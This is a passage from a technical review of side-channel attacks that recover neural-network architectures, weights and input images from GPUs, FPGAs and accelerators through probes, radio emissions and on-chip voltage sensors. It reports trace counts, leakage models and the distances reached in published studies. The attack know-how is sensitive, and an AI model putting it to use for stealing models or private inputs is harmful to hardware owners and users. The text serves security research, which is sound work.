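Averaging ten runs adds little to the recording time and leaves a ninth as much data to analyse. When more than about 66 runs are averaged, the other registers contribute more noise than the instruments.

### When the leak moves

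At 920 MHz, a clock cycle lasts 1.09 nanoseconds, so an alignment error of half a nanosecond is enough to make the analysis compare different parts of the cycle. The simplest correction is static alignment, in which software finds a recognisable pattern in each trace and shifts the whole trace until the patterns line up. This corrects a recording that started slightly early or late.

Static alignment does not correct for variations in clock speed. A 40-microsecond recording at 920 MHz covers about 36,800 cycles. If the clock runs 0.01% faster in one run than in another, two traces that match at the start will be almost four cycles apart at the end. An attacker can deal with slow drift by aligning the traces again close to each target, because over 100 cycles the same difference in speed shifts the leak by only a hundredth of a cycle.

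Elastic alignment stretches some parts of a trace and compresses others until it matches a reference trace. Unlike a single shift, it can correct pauses and changes of speed at many points, but it takes more computation and needs a trace with a clear shape. In a noisy trace, the software may match one random peak to another and distort the samples that contain the leak, particularly when the target is a weight.

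A GPU's scheduler may run warp A before warp B in one run and after it in the next. Elastic alignment stretches traces in time but keeps events in their original order, so it cannot correct this reordering.

The attacker can instead add up the measurements from several neighbouring cycles. Suppose a leak is equally likely to occur in any of k cycles. Any one cycle contains the leak in only one trace in k, so an attacker who looks at a single cycle sees the correlation fall by a factor of k and needs k² times as many traces. The sum of all k cycles always contains the leak, but it also contains k cycles of noise. If the noise in each cycle is independent, the correlation falls by a factor of only √k and the attacker needs k times as many traces.

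| Cycles over which the leak is spread | Increase in traces, using one cycle | Increase in traces, adding up all the cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 9 times | 3 times |
| 5 | 25 times | 5 times |

In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues found that a moving average over three to five clock cycles made the leakage from a GPU clearer. They think uncertain scheduling partly explains the improvement. The best number of cycles to average depends on the chip. If the leak always fell in the same cycle, averaging over five would make the attack need about five times as many traces.

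### Sixteen registers and one weight

Suppose 16 registers change at the same moment, each adding an equal and independent amount of variation to the trace. An attacker who predicts the bit flips in one register explains a sixteenth of the variance. With no other noise, the correlation is

r = 1/√16 = 0.25

Without instrument noise, the correlation is 1 if the attacker predicts the total number of bit flips in all 16 registers and 0.25 if the attacker predicts the flips in only one. Instrument noise lowers both correlations by the same factor, so the first remains four times the second. When the correlations are small, the number of traces is proportional to 1/r², so the one-register model requires 16 times as many traces. For example, if the correlation is 0.04 for the 16-register model and 0.01 for the one-register model, the attacks require about 17,300 and 277,000 traces respectively.

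The fuller model is practical only if one unknown weight determines all 16 predictions. This happens when a chip multiplies the same weight by 16 known inputs at once. If each register depended on a different INT8 weight, the attacker would have to test 256¹⁶ combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

When the registers do share a weight, parallel computation can help the attacker, because together they produce 16 times the signal variance of a single register. If most of the noise comes from the instruments, the SNR is therefore 16 times higher than for one register updated alone.

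### The attack on Tensor Cores

In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues used this kind of model to attack the Tensor Cores of a Jetson Orin Nano. They ran its GPU at 920 MHz, compared with 625 MHz in *BarraCUDA*. The target network had two convolutional layers, each with 32 kernels of 3×3 INT8 weights. The attack covered the first layer, which has 288 weights.

The infrared image of the die showed 16 streaming multiprocessors, eight of which work on this GPU model. Running programs on the GPU reveals which ones are active. Each multiprocessor has four sections, each with its own registers, arithmetic units and Tensor Core. The results of a Tensor Core instruction overwrite registers in these sections, so the team placed the probe above or beside one section. They chose the probe position using two leakage tests, one that varied the inputs and one that varied a weight.

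A single Tensor Core instruction multiplies a 16×16 matrix of inputs by a 16×8 matrix of weights and adds the products to 128 running totals. Each row of inputs comes from a different patch of the image, and each column of weights comes from a different kernel. A given weight therefore affects 16 of the 128 totals, one for each patch. The leakage model adds up the Hamming distances (HD) for those 16:

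P = HD(old total 1, new total 1) + … + HD(old total 16, new total 16)

The other 112 updates count as noise. If all 128 contributed equally and independently to the trace and nothing else affected it, this model would have a correlation of √(16/128), or about 0.35, compared with about 0.09 for a model of one update. The updates are not fully independent, because the other 112 totals combine the same inputs with weights from seven other kernels.

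The instruction can combine up to 16 weights in each total, in which case an attacker would have to guess 128 bits at once. The program for this layer loaded only four weights per kernel, and the team set three of the four inputs to zero, as they had in *BarraCUDA*. They expect that guessing all four weights at once would take more traces. They also suggest setting two inputs to zero and guessing two weights at a time.

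The GPU divided the layer's 512 threads into 16 warps and sent four to each of four multiprocessors. Each multiprocessor applied all the layer's weights to a different part of the input, so in theory a probe over one of them could pick up every weight. The team found that every active multiprocessor leaked weights, but one alone did not necessarily leak them all. They recovered all 288 weights, but an attacker might need recordings from several probe positions.

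*Kraken* gives the average number of traces for the warp model as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in another soon after. By the standard estimate, these correspond to correlations of about 0.010 and 0.017. *Kraken*'s attack faced a faster clock and more parallel arithmetic than the INT8 attack in *BarraCUDA* on the same type of board. Its average is no lower than that attack's if 300,000 is right, and a third as high if 100,000 is right. *Kraken* does not give results for a one-register model on the same traces, so the 16-fold saving remains theoretical.

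### Combining leaks from different moments

The GPU uses each kernel weight many times in a single run. Horvath and colleagues combined two or three of these uses, aiming to reduce the number of traces needed. They added the predictions for the separate instructions and squared the sum of the corresponding trace samples. Cryptographers use similar combinations to attack chips that split a secret into random parts and process them at different times, although the weight here is not split.

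With three leaks combined, the eighth weight of the first kernel reached rank 0 after slightly more than 10,000 traces. This is one example, not an average for the layer.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from combining the leaks. Adding two samples with independent signals and independent noise doubles both the signal variance and the noise variance, so the SNR stays the same. Squaring the sum changes little if its average is far from zero. Combining leaks could still help if scheduling sometimes moves part of one leak into the other's sample, since the sum then captures both. The probe position may also have contributed, because the examples with two and three leaks came from different multiprocessors. Horvath and colleagues say that finding the best position still matters most, and that each position has only a limited number of leaks to combine.

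Another method, which the paper leaves for future work, is to test the candidates against each leak separately and then combine the scores. With three independent leaks of equal strength, this should reduce the number of traces to about a third.

### Neighbours that share an input

Li and colleagues found that 20,000 traces were enough for a column of three processing elements, but 460,000 were not enough for a 3×3 grid. They explain that neighbouring columns in a systolic array multiply the same input by different weights, so an attacker cannot describe their combined signal with one unknown weight.

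This gap arises because the elements share inputs, which creates false matches. Suppose one element multiplies an input by 20 while its neighbour multiplies the same input by 50. When the attacker tests candidates for the first weight, 50 also fits part of the signal. Additional traces make the peaks for 20 and 50 clearer but do not show which weight belongs to which element. If the six additional elements had produced only independent noise, the total variance would have at most tripled, and about 60,000 traces should have been enough.

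Li and colleagues separated the columns' signals by profiling an identical board one column at a time. They also knew the details of the hardware design and had assigned each element its own square region of the FPGA.

Yoshida and colleagues had better results with ordinary correlation analysis on a different 3×3 design, a wavefront array in which each element keeps its own running total while the weights pass down the column. Each weight is therefore combined with three different inputs in three elements, which gives the attacker three chances to recover it. The attack recovered all nine weights with 20,000 traces. On their TPU-style array, where the weights stay in place as in Li and colleagues' design, it identified only six of the nine with 50,000 traces.

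Yoshida and colleagues expect the same procedure to work on larger arrays if more traces or a local probe are used to overcome the noise. But both teams measured at most nine elements, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that more traces may not be enough when elements share inputs. Brosch and colleagues conclude from existing research that an attacker cannot recover the weights of a highly parallel accelerator from its total power or overall emissions, and needs a local probe.

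They base this partly on a 2024 attack by Gongye and colleagues on a commercial FPGA accelerator whose design is encrypted. According to *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026), electromagnetic measurements revealed how the accelerator moved data and scheduled its work. Gongye and colleagues also extracted weights from the first two layers. However, Brosch and colleagues note that the extraction worked only for kernels with one input and one output channel, and that even two channels made the attack harder. A colour image has three input channels, and most convolutional layers produce many output channels, so this result applies to very few real networks.

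### Recovering an architecture with Linux in the background

Background activity is a smaller obstacle when the target is the network's architecture. In *AI Attacks AI*, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay measured the power use of NVDLA, an accelerator with a public design that Nvidia includes in its Jetson Xavier boards. They ran the smallest version of NVDLA at 50 MHz on an FPGA, together with a simple 100 MHz processor running Linux.

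A four-layer network took about half a second to run. At 2 billion samples per second, recording the whole run would have produced about a billion samples, more than the oscilloscope could store. The same run was therefore repeated many times, and a later section was recorded each time. An attacker could do the same only if they can make the device repeat a run and each section starts at a predictable time.

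Operations overlapped in the traces because the accelerator added up products and biases while it was still multiplying, and sometimes fetched data from memory as well. Linux tasks added irregular peaks. Much of the noise lay between 5 and 20 MHz and obscured the pooling layers, which use little power. The clearest signal came from a filter that removed frequencies above 100 MHz, followed by one that removed those below 35 MHz. An additional filter around the processor's clock frequency made almost no difference, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to the accelerator being much larger than the processor.

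Parallel computation helped this attack. The accelerator can process up to eight kernels at once, and the height of the trace increased with the number of active kernels. A layer with 20 kernels runs in batches of eight, eight and four. An attacker can count the batches from the layer's duration and estimate the size of the last one from the height of the trace. Larger kernels also took longer, so the attacker could infer their size from the timing.

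Gupta and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise these differences, using traces from networks they had designed, and then tested them on 100 traces from LeNet:

| Property of LeNet | Accuracy | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kernels processed in parallel | 100% | 3 |
| Size of the convolution kernel | 100% | 3 |
| Size of the pooling window | 99% | 2 |
| Type of pooling (average or maximum) | 95% | 2 |

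All the traces came from the first convolutional and pooling layers, and random guessing would be correct a third or half of the time. The attack did not target the weights, but it shows that an operating system does not necessarily hide a layer's structure on a slow accelerator.

### What simulated traces leave out

Researchers who simulate a chip choose which disturbances to include, so a success rate on simulated traces can be much weaker evidence than the same rate on measured traces. Two attacks on compute-in-memory chips with good results used only simulated traces.

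Wang and colleagues simulated LeNet on 23 blocks of resistive memory. To find the number of outputs of each layer, their attacker counts how often the converters beside the memory run. They tested this at four sampling rates and added white noise, which is random and spread evenly over all frequencies, with a standard deviation of up to 3 milliwatts:

| Samples per second | No noise | 1 mW | 2 mW | 3 mW |
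|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | Works | Works | Works | Fails for fully connected layers |
| 1 billion | Works | Works | Fails for fully connected layers | Fails for fully connected layers |
| 500 million | Works | Fails for fully connected layers | Fails | Fails |
| 200 million | Fails for fully connected layers | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Fully connected layers were the first that the attack failed to identify, because the chip runs each one only once per image. The first convolutional layer runs 784 times, so the attacker has many chances to identify the same pattern. The method for estimating kernel size tolerated more noise because it averages power over many repetitions, which cancels most of the random noise. At 1 billion samples per second, it still worked with 3 milliwatts of noise. However, the attacker must know which part of the trace to average, and low sampling rates made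 that part hard to identify.

The table covers random noise and sampling rate, but not the other disturbances a real attacker would face. Each block had its own power trace, with no contribution from the other 22 blocks. The noise was independent of the chip's activity, and the simulation did not include the package, the smoothing of the supply current or jitter. The attacker also knew the design of the memory blocks and could hold back each image until the chip had finished the previous one. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could isolate a block half a millimetre wide with a fine probe, or etch the chip and connect directly to each block's power line, but they did not test either method.

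*Extracting Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Through Power Analysis of Adder-Trees* (Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues, 2024) reports recovering all the four-bit weights from a digital compute-in-memory design, in which memory cells multiply single bits and a tree of adders combines the results. The power traces came from a gate-level simulation of the adder tree in a 40-nanometre process and contained no noise.

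Their attacker controls the inputs and switches on one weight at a time. The adder tree's power use then depends on how many 1s the weight contains in binary, and a clustering program sorts the traces into five groups, from no 1s to four. Weights in the same group, such as 7, 11, 13 and 14, which all contain three 1s, are still indistinguishable. The attacker therefore switches on a second weight that is already known. If that weight is 1, the sums are 8, 12, 14 and 15, which contain one, two, three and four 1s, so the power use now identifies the unknown weight.

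The logic of the attack is sound, but the 100% figure depends on measuring the power of one adder tree alone. The published chip that the simulation represents has 64 trees, each connected to 256 weights. If the trees received the same inputs, switching on one row would activate 64 weights at once, and the total power would reveal only their combined effect. An attacker would need a way to separate the trees' signals, such as a local probe.

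Mir and colleagues argue that the groups are distinct enough for the attack to work despite noise, but they did not test this by adding noise. The simulated power levels were below about 2.5 microwatts, and neighbouring groups were about half a microwatt apart or less. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 milliwatt, the lowest nonzero level that Wang and colleagues tried on a different circuit, would be at least 2,000 times larger than that gap. An attacker would have to average about 4 million recordings of each weight just to reduce the noise to the size of the gap.

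## What can still be recovered from metres away?

From several metres away, researchers have recovered most of a network's architecture, even through a wall. No published attack appears to have extracted a network's weights from that distance. The closest attempt, made from one metre, ranked the correct values of three individual weights at or near the top of the list of candidates, but the researchers assumed that the attacker already knew seven related weights in each case.

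### How a clock signal carries information

The wires that carry a clock signal also act as an antenna and emit a radio wave at the clock's frequency. If the chip's activity changes the current in those wires, the wave becomes stronger or weaker, much as an AM radio station varies the strength of its carrier wave to transmit sound. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues model the signal as

s(t) = A(t) · cos(2πft + φ)

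where f is the carrier's frequency, φ is its phase and A(t) is its changing strength, which contains the information. A software-defined radio, a receiver that does most of its processing in software, can tune to f and keep only A(t). It therefore does not have to sample as fast as the carrier oscillates. A layer may last several milliseconds, while a 2.5 GHz carrier completes a cycle every 0.4 nanoseconds.

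A computer emits thousands of periodic signals, but only a few vary with the work it is doing. In *FASE* (2015), Callan, Zajić and Prvulovic describe a way to find those few, using the same kind of side peaks that Bae and colleagues used to choose a probe position. Their test program switched between two activities, such as reading from main memory and reading from the processor's cache, 43,300 times a second. A carrier that responded to memory use therefore had peaks 43.3 kHz to either side. When the researchers changed the switching rate, these peaks moved but the signals of radio stations did not.

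In measurements from 30 centimetres away, the strongest signals that varied with activity came from voltage regulators, memory clocks and memory refresh. The processor's own clock signal was weak, and Callan and colleagues saw no change in it when the processor's activity changed.

Voltage regulators emit strong signals because they switch large currents. A regulator reduces a supply of 12 volts or more to the roughly 1 volt a chip needs by sending current in pulses, typically a few hundred thousand times a second. When the chip draws more current, the pulses get longer. *A New Side-Channel Vulnerability on Modern Computers by Exploiting Electromagnetic Emanations* (2020) describes receiving such signals from laptops several metres away and through an office wall. The signals showed when the processor was active and for how long. However, these regulators sent at most about one pulse per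 microsecond, and a 2.5 GHz GPU completes 2,500 clock cycles in that time. A signal that slow can reveal a layer but probably can't isolate a single multiplication.

Memory clocks carry well because they run along centimetres of wiring between the processor and separate memory chips. The field that a small loop of wire radiates to a distance r is proportional to

I · S · f² / r

where I is the current and S is the loop's area. At the same current and frequency, a loop of one square centimetre therefore produces a field 100 times stronger than a loop of one square millimetre. The currents that depend on a particular weight flow mostly in much smaller loops on the die. Horvath and colleagues also found that a desktop GPU radiated much more strongly at its memory's frequency than at its core clock's frequency.

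### Where the far field begins

In the far field, radiated waves dominate and their amplitude falls as 1/r. Doubling the distance then cuts the SNR by a factor of four if the noise stays the same, compared with a factor of 64 in the near field of a small loop. The usual formula for the boundary is

R = 2D² / λ

where D is the largest dimension of the emitter and λ is the wavelength. The result depends heavily on which part of the computer radiates. The table gives the boundary for the frequencies used in the three GPU attacks described below:

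| Emitter | 1,700 MHz (*CLAIRVOYANCE*) | 2,565 MHz (*Kraken*) | 5,000 MHz (ModelSpy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die, 2.5 cm | 0.7 cm | 1.1 cm | 2.1 cm |
| Graphics card, 30 cm | 1.0 m | 1.5 m | 3.0 m |

*Kraken* calculates from the size of the die that the far field begins about 1 centimetre away, but Horvath and colleagues acknowledge that the die may not be the source of the radiation. If the whole card radiates, their measurements at 25 and 100 centimetres were both too close to be in the far field. The antenna would still have received radiated waves, because the near field, where strength falls steeply with distance, extends only to about λ/2π, or 1.9 centimetres at this frequency. But waves from different parts of the card would have arrived out of step, so the signal might not have followed the 1/r rule. The "far-field" result at one metre is therefore an uncertain guide to what an attacker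 would receive at five metres.

A regulator that switches a million times a second produces a signal with a wavelength of 300 metres, so its near field extends about 48 metres (λ/2π). An attacker a few metres away is within that field, and the signal reaches that far only because the currents are large.

### CLAIRVOYANCE: layers read by eye

In *CLAIRVOYANCE* (2022), Liang, Zhan and colleagues reported what they believed was the first attack to extract a network's architecture from a modern GPU at a distance. They placed an antenna two metres from a computer with an Nvidia RTX 2080, first with a clear path and then with a 16-centimetre-thick drywall partition in between. The GPU's memory transferred data at 13,600 MHz, and the useful carrier was at an eighth of that, 1,700 MHz.

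Manufacturers vary clock frequencies slightly to limit interference with other devices. This spreads the carrier over several megahertz, so a narrow filter removes part of the useful signal along with the noise. An attacker can learn the pattern of variation from an identical GPU and reverse it. After this correction, most of the carrier's energy lay within 0.4 MHz, and a filter could remove much of the noise without hiding the network's layers.

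Liang and colleagues then identified layers by eye in traces of VGG16 and ResNet18, two common image classifiers. Convolutional layers began with strong spikes and ended with a gap, while fully connected layers looked more even. Short operations such as ReLU and pooling were hard to tell apart. The researchers sometimes inferred a pooling layer because the convolutional layer after it took only about half as long as the one before it.

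An attacker can estimate kernel size, stride (how far the kernel moves at each step) and the number of kernels from each layer's duration, but some combinations take nearly the same time. For one input size, a layer with 5×5 kernels and a stride of two lasted 25,517 samples on average with 32 kernels and 26,150 with 64. The standard deviations were 190 and 300 samples, so an attacker might need several runs to tell the two apart.

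Liang and colleagues do not give an overall accuracy, and they state that their method cannot recover parameters. The method also needs a busy GPU. The layers were no longer distinguishable with batches of three 28×28 images.

### ModelSpy: automatic reconstruction

Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented ModelSpy in *Peering Inside the Black-Box* at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026. ModelSpy uses a neural network instead of visual inspection and can reconstruct previously unseen architectures. Its antenna and radio fit in a backpack.

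The team tested five graphics cards from Nvidia's RTX 30 and 40 series. They tuned the radio to 5 GHz, just below a band that Wi-Fi uses, although the cards' memory clocks were above 6 GHz. Each memory access changes the signal abruptly, which spreads energy over a wide range of frequencies, so the same activity was detectable anywhere from 5 to 6 GHz.

The radio took 8 million samples a second. Software removed brief spikes, averaged every 800 samples into one and smoothed the result, which left 10,000 values a second. The reconstruction network then labelled each value with a layer type and estimated the layer's hyperparameters. It processed the whole trace at once, so it could use clear sections to help interpret noisy ones.

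Such a network needs many labelled examples, partly because a GPU can carry out the same convolution with different algorithms that leave different traces. Labelling radio recordings by hand is slow, so Xiao and colleagues first trained the network on records of memory activity from inside their own GPUs, covering 2,300 architectures, which software could label automatically. They then adjusted the network using radio recordings of 260 more architectures and tested it on another 260. The first stage raised the accuracy in identifying layer types from 92.5% to 97.6%.

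That 97.6% is the average for the five cards, with the antenna one metre away in the standard setup. It is the share of time steps with the correct layer label, so a long layer counts for more than a short one. Another measure is the number of layers an attacker would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the recovered sequence, divided by the true sequence's length. This averaged 0.14 overall, and ranged from 0.046 for versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier, to 0.20 for ResNet-101. A standard ResNet-101 has about 340 operations, counting every convolution, normalisation, activation and addition, so an error of 0.20 means almost 70 corrections, even though most of the trace has the right labels.

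The network estimated 94.0% of hyperparameters correctly. Accuracy was lower for layers made up of brief operations, at 84.2% for fully connected layers and 78.3% for LSTMs, which process sequences step by step.

The recovered architectures were still useful. When the team trained four of them on the victims' training data, the resulting networks' image classification accuracy differed from the originals' by less than one percentage point. This is a weak test, because quite different architectures can reach similar accuracy on the same images. The team also used recovered architectures to create adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, these fooled five victim networks 54% of the time on average, compared with 31% for examples made with a mixture of common architectures.

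Much of that advantage may come from recognising the right family of networks. Against ResNet-101, adversarial examples made with the much shallower ResNet-34 succeeded 56% of the time, as often as those made with ModelSpy's reconstruction.

### Distance, walls and the wrong training data

Xiao and colleagues varied the conditions one at a time, mostly using an RTX 3060 Ti and 100 unfamiliar architectures. The last two rows of the table are averages over pairs of different GPU models, calculated from the paper's results.

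| Condition | Layer labels correct | Hyperparameters correct |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle or added interference | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Behind glass | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Behind wood | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Behind concrete | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Wi-Fi router 2 m from the victim | 96.6% | 85.5% |
| Wi-Fi router 1 m from the victim | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| Antenna 5 m away | about 87% | 81.7% |
| Trained with PyTorch, victim uses TensorFlow | 66.9% | 65.3% |
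| Trained on another GPU of the same generation | 90.1% | 83.0% |
| Trained on a GPU of the other generation | 70.5% | 67.7% |

Xiao and colleagues describe the attack as effective up to six metres, but the often-quoted figure of 97.6% does not apply at that distance. At seven metres, 42.3% of the layer labels were correct.

Accuracy fell surprisingly steeply between five and seven metres. By the 1/r rule, moving from one metre to five cuts the SNR by a factor of 25, yet accuracy fell by only about ten percentage points. Moving from five metres to seven halves the SNR again, and accuracy fell by more than 40 points. The signal may have become too weak for the network to recognise layers, or reflections in the room may have weakened it at seven metres. A different antenna could therefore change the attack's range. In a preliminary test with a parabolic dish, the attack worked from more than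 ten metres.

Walls made little difference, but the paper does not report a test through a wall at the longest distances. The router interfered more when it was close to the victim. It was transmitting at 5.18 GHz, near the frequency the attacker was monitoring.

Unsuitable training data reduced accuracy more than any wall did. PyTorch and TensorFlow, two software libraries for running neural networks, carry out the same layer differently. Training on both raised the accuracy for TensorFlow victims to 95.0%. An attacker who does not know which software or GPU the victim uses can therefore compensate by training on several setups, as long as the victim's is among them. Layers with unusual settings, such as kernels of even width, remain difficult to recover if the training data does not include them.

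The tests also made the attack easier by keeping the GPU busy. Each run processed a batch of 64 to 784 inputs, while a camera or robot might process one image at a time. Each recording covered a single GPU, but large language models often run on several at once. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the GPUs' signals but have not tried this. They did record smaller language models on one GPU and could see the alternating blocks of the architecture in the traces.

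### Kraken: three weights from one metre

Horvath and colleagues looked for weights instead. They ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, on an Nvidia RTX 4090 and tuned a software-defined radio to 2,565 MHz, the standard boost frequency of the GPU's core clock. They chose this signal over the stronger memory signal because the core clock is closer to the circuits that process the weights.

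Coarse information was easy to see in the trace. Each generated token appeared as a separate block, so an attacker could count the tokens, and larger batches took longer to process.

Leakage tests with 300,000 traces also detected the effect of changing a single weight. The batches in these tests contained many copies of the same input, which made the GPU repeat the same calculation and could have strengthened the leak. A real service would usually process different prompts together.

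With a batch of 128, monitoring software showed the core clock at 2,865 MHz, but the leak was still at 2,565 MHz and the radiation at 2,865 MHz was negligible. This mismatch raises questions about the source of the signal. Horvath and colleagues suggest that the clock jumps between the two frequencies.

For the extraction, the antenna was 100 centimetres from the die, with a sheet of glass in between. The team targeted one weight in each of the three first-layer matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, which the model uses to relate tokens to one another. They recorded 500 traces for each of 4,000 inputs, 2 million in all, and averaged the traces for each input. The leakage model summed the activity of a whole warp, as in their attack on the Jetson.

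Each result in the GPU's registers combined eight weights. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew seven of them and tested 5,106 candidates for the eighth:

| Matrix | Rank of the true weight |
|---|---|
| Query | 0 |
| Key | 4 |
| Value | 11 |

Only the query weight was fully recovered. The other two ranks are still far better than chance, since a random ranking would put the true value in the top 12 only about once in 425 times. However, *Kraken* presents these as examples and does not report what share of the weights it tried would rank this high.

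At 25 centimetres without the glass, 1 million traces gave better results than 2 million at 100 centimetres through the glass. Both the distance and the obstacle changed, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. The longer distance alone should require 16 times as many traces under the 1/r rule.

Horvath and colleagues say the attack has limited practical use. The largest limitation is that the attacker must already know seven of the weights. Otherwise, the attacker would have to guess the combined contribution of the other seven products, a 32-bit number, which multiplies the number of candidates by more than four billion. That contribution would also have to stay the same while the eighth input varied. An attacker cannot arrange this just by choosing prompts, because a language model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers. The researchers suggest that holding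 some of the values constant might take a laser, which would require access to the chip, so the attack could no longer be carried out entirely from a distance.

### Why a longer range for layers says little about weights

ModelSpy keeps one value for every 0.1 milliseconds, or about 200,000 cycles of a 2 GHz clock. This is enough to follow layers, but it averages away the effect of any single multiplication. Two networks with the same architecture and different weights read and write nearly the same amounts of memory at the same times, so their traces would look almost identical even with the antenna beside the GPU. A larger antenna would let ModelSpy identify layers from further away but not reveal the weights.

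The radio in *Kraken* took 4 million samples a second, so each sample covered about 640 clock cycles, whereas the oscilloscope in the near-field attack took 22 samples per cycle. A radio with a wider bandwidth could distinguish events that are closer together in time, but it would also let in more noise.

*Kraken* also requires much longer access to the victim than ModelSpy. ModelSpy's recordings lasted 0.12 seconds on average, so someone walking past could make one. To collect *Kraken*'s 2 million traces, an attacker would have to make the model process 4,000 known inputs 500 times each, which would take more than two days at ten runs a second. Under the 1/r rule, repeating the attack from six metres would require 36 times as many traces, or about 83 days of recording. A more directional antenna could offset much of that increase, but the attacker would still need the seven other weights.

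## What can be recovered without a probe, through the power supply or on-chip sensors?

An attacker who cannot hold a probe near a chip can still measure its voltage with a circuit on the same chip, or its current at the power cable. Researchers have used such measurements to recover network architectures, hardware settings and rough versions of input images, and to distinguish training from other work on an Nvidia data-centre GPU. Weights are much harder to recover this way, except on small, slow chips such as the FPGAs that Li et al. and Yoshida et al. attacked.

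### A voltage sensor made of ordinary logic

An FPGA can hold several users' circuits at once. The circuits exchange no data, but they draw current from the same supply network. When one of them suddenly draws more current, the voltage across the chip drops slightly, which slows the other circuits a little.

A time-to-digital converter (TDC) measures this slowdown. The attacker uses part of the FPGA to build a chain of simple logic elements and repeatedly sends a signal down it. After a fixed time, a row of latches records how many elements the signal has passed. This count falls when the voltage drops.

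An attacker who uses an on-chip sensor needs no physical access, and the package and heat sink do not obstruct the measurement. Because the sensor is on the die, the board's decoupling capacitors smooth its signal less than they smooth an external measurement of the supply current.

A TDC samples more slowly than a good oscilloscope. The two FPGA studies described below took 50 million and 100 million samples per second, while *BarraCUDA* needed about 5 billion to attack a GPU. The attacker can partly make up for this by running the sensor from a clock synchronised with the victim's. The samples then fall at the same points in every cycle of the victim's clock, and one or two per cycle may be enough.

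A TDC is also less precise than an oscilloscope. One with 128 latches can return at most 129 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit oscilloscope. Jákli, Rák and Cserey (2024), in *High-Resolution, Multi-Channel FPGA-Based Time-to-Digital Converter*, used a TDC to time pulses and measured a precision of 20 picoseconds over a range of 3 nanoseconds. If a voltage sensor were equally precise and its delay changed in proportion to the voltage, one sample would have an error of about 0.7%, or 7 millivolts on a 1-volt supply. Averaging 100 samples would reduce the error to 0.7 millivolts if the errors were independent. An 8-bit oscilloscope set to a 10-millivolt range has steps of 0.04 millivolts.

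A TDC also picks up noise from other circuits because it responds to everything on the shared supply, whereas a small probe can single out one region of a chip. How strongly the TDC responds to the victim depends on where the two circuits are and how the supply network connects them.

Neither FPGA study measured the same victim with both a TDC and an external probe. *VolTune* (2026) compares a simpler built-in sensor, the voltage readout of an FPGA board's power controller, with an oscilloscope. Both showed the same overall change in voltage, but the readout gave much less detail about the timing of that change.

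### Images from a neighbour's circuit

In *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (October 2026), Etim, Erol and Szefer used a TDC to recover photographs from a neighbouring circuit. The victim circuit computed one of the 64 filters in the first layer of the image classifier VGG-19, with a 3×3 kernel for each colour channel. Only this circuit and the sensor were running on the FPGA.

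A pixel value with more 1s in binary causes more switching in the multiplier, so the sensor readings follow each pixel's Hamming weight, the number of 1s in its value. Hamming weight is a poor guide to brightness. For example, 127 and 128 look almost the same, but 127 has seven 1s and 128 has one. The team therefore trained five types of image classifier on pictures that showed Hamming weights instead of brightness. Given exact Hamming weights computed in software for 50,000 photographs, the classifiers chose the correct class out of 1,000 between 59% and 74% of the time.

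Those percentages come from software tests. On hardware, the team tested the attack on only nine images, chosen for their high or low contrast. The best classifier identified four of them, and the one that had scored 74% in software identified two. No classifier identified any of the three low-contrast images. Four out of nine is far better than chance, but nine images are too few for a reliable success rate.

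In a second attack, the team treated the sensor readings as brightness, which they describe as an optimistic assumption. The recovered images had an average structural similarity of 0.42 to the five original photographs, where 1 means identical. Shrinking the originals to the recovered images' 222×222 resolution and enlarging them again gave 0.78, so the low resolution explains only part of the loss.

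The attack recovered real colours only when the accelerator processed the red, green and blue channels separately. When the accelerator processed them together, the traces gave a greyscale image, to which a colouring program added estimated colours. These looked plausible but did not improve the average similarity to the original.

### What the amplified signal means

Each capture contained 2²⁰ samples and lasted 21 milliseconds. That covered one colour channel of half an image, so a full colour image took six captures and about 6.3 million samples. The victim had to process the same image more than once. The procedure took about 33 minutes per image, almost all of it spent copying data off the board.

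Etim and colleagues say they took this number of samples to average out noise, and also because the sensor's buffer could hold no more. The attacker could take about 42 samples per output pixel because the victim ran at only 25 MHz. Accelerators on cloud FPGAs typically run at 100 to 300 MHz. At those speeds, the same sensor would take between 4 and 11 samples per pixel if each pixel took the same number of clock cycles.

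The team also modified the victim accelerator to make its power use vary more with each pixel's Hamming weight, because their board was not suited to power measurements. They argue that this only strengthens an existing leak, and that without the modification an attacker would need more measurements or a better sensor.

A real attacker could not modify the victim's circuit, however, and might need many more measurements. The paper does not give the strength of the amplification or any results without it. If the amplification made the signal ten times larger, an attacker facing the original circuit would need about 100 times as many recordings at low SNR. At 33 minutes per set, that would take 55 hours, and the victim would have to keep processing the same image throughout.

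The amplification also favours the attacker's leakage model, because it strengthens exactly the part of the signal that the attack uses. In an ordinary multiplier, power use depends on the previous input and the partial sum as well as on the current pixel. The experiment therefore shows that a TDC can recover an image from a strong enough signal, but not that an unmodified accelerator produces such a signal.

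The attack also requires a cloud service that lets different customers share an FPGA. Amazon's current service gives each FPGA to one customer at a time.

### Hardware settings from four traces

Coarser information is easier to obtain. In *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (2025), Lomet, Salvador and colleagues used the same model of board but ran the victim at 100 MHz, with Linux active on the neighbouring processor. They do not report amplifying the victim's signal.

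The target was a dataflow accelerator, which gives every layer its own hardware so that all the layers can process different images at once. The designer chooses how many processing elements work in parallel and how many bits represent each number. An attacker needs both settings to build a suitable leakage model for recovering the weights.

Lomet and colleagues built eight versions of an accelerator for a five-layer network that recognised handwritten digits. They combined four levels of parallelism with either four-bit or six-bit numbers, and recorded 800 traces of each version. A statistical method called principal component analysis reduced each trace from 129,000 samples to 40 numbers that captured the main differences between traces. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then identified the settings:

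| Traces used | Level of parallelism correct (4 options) | Number of bits correct (2 options) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.7% | 93.7% |
| Average of four | 100% | 99.9% |

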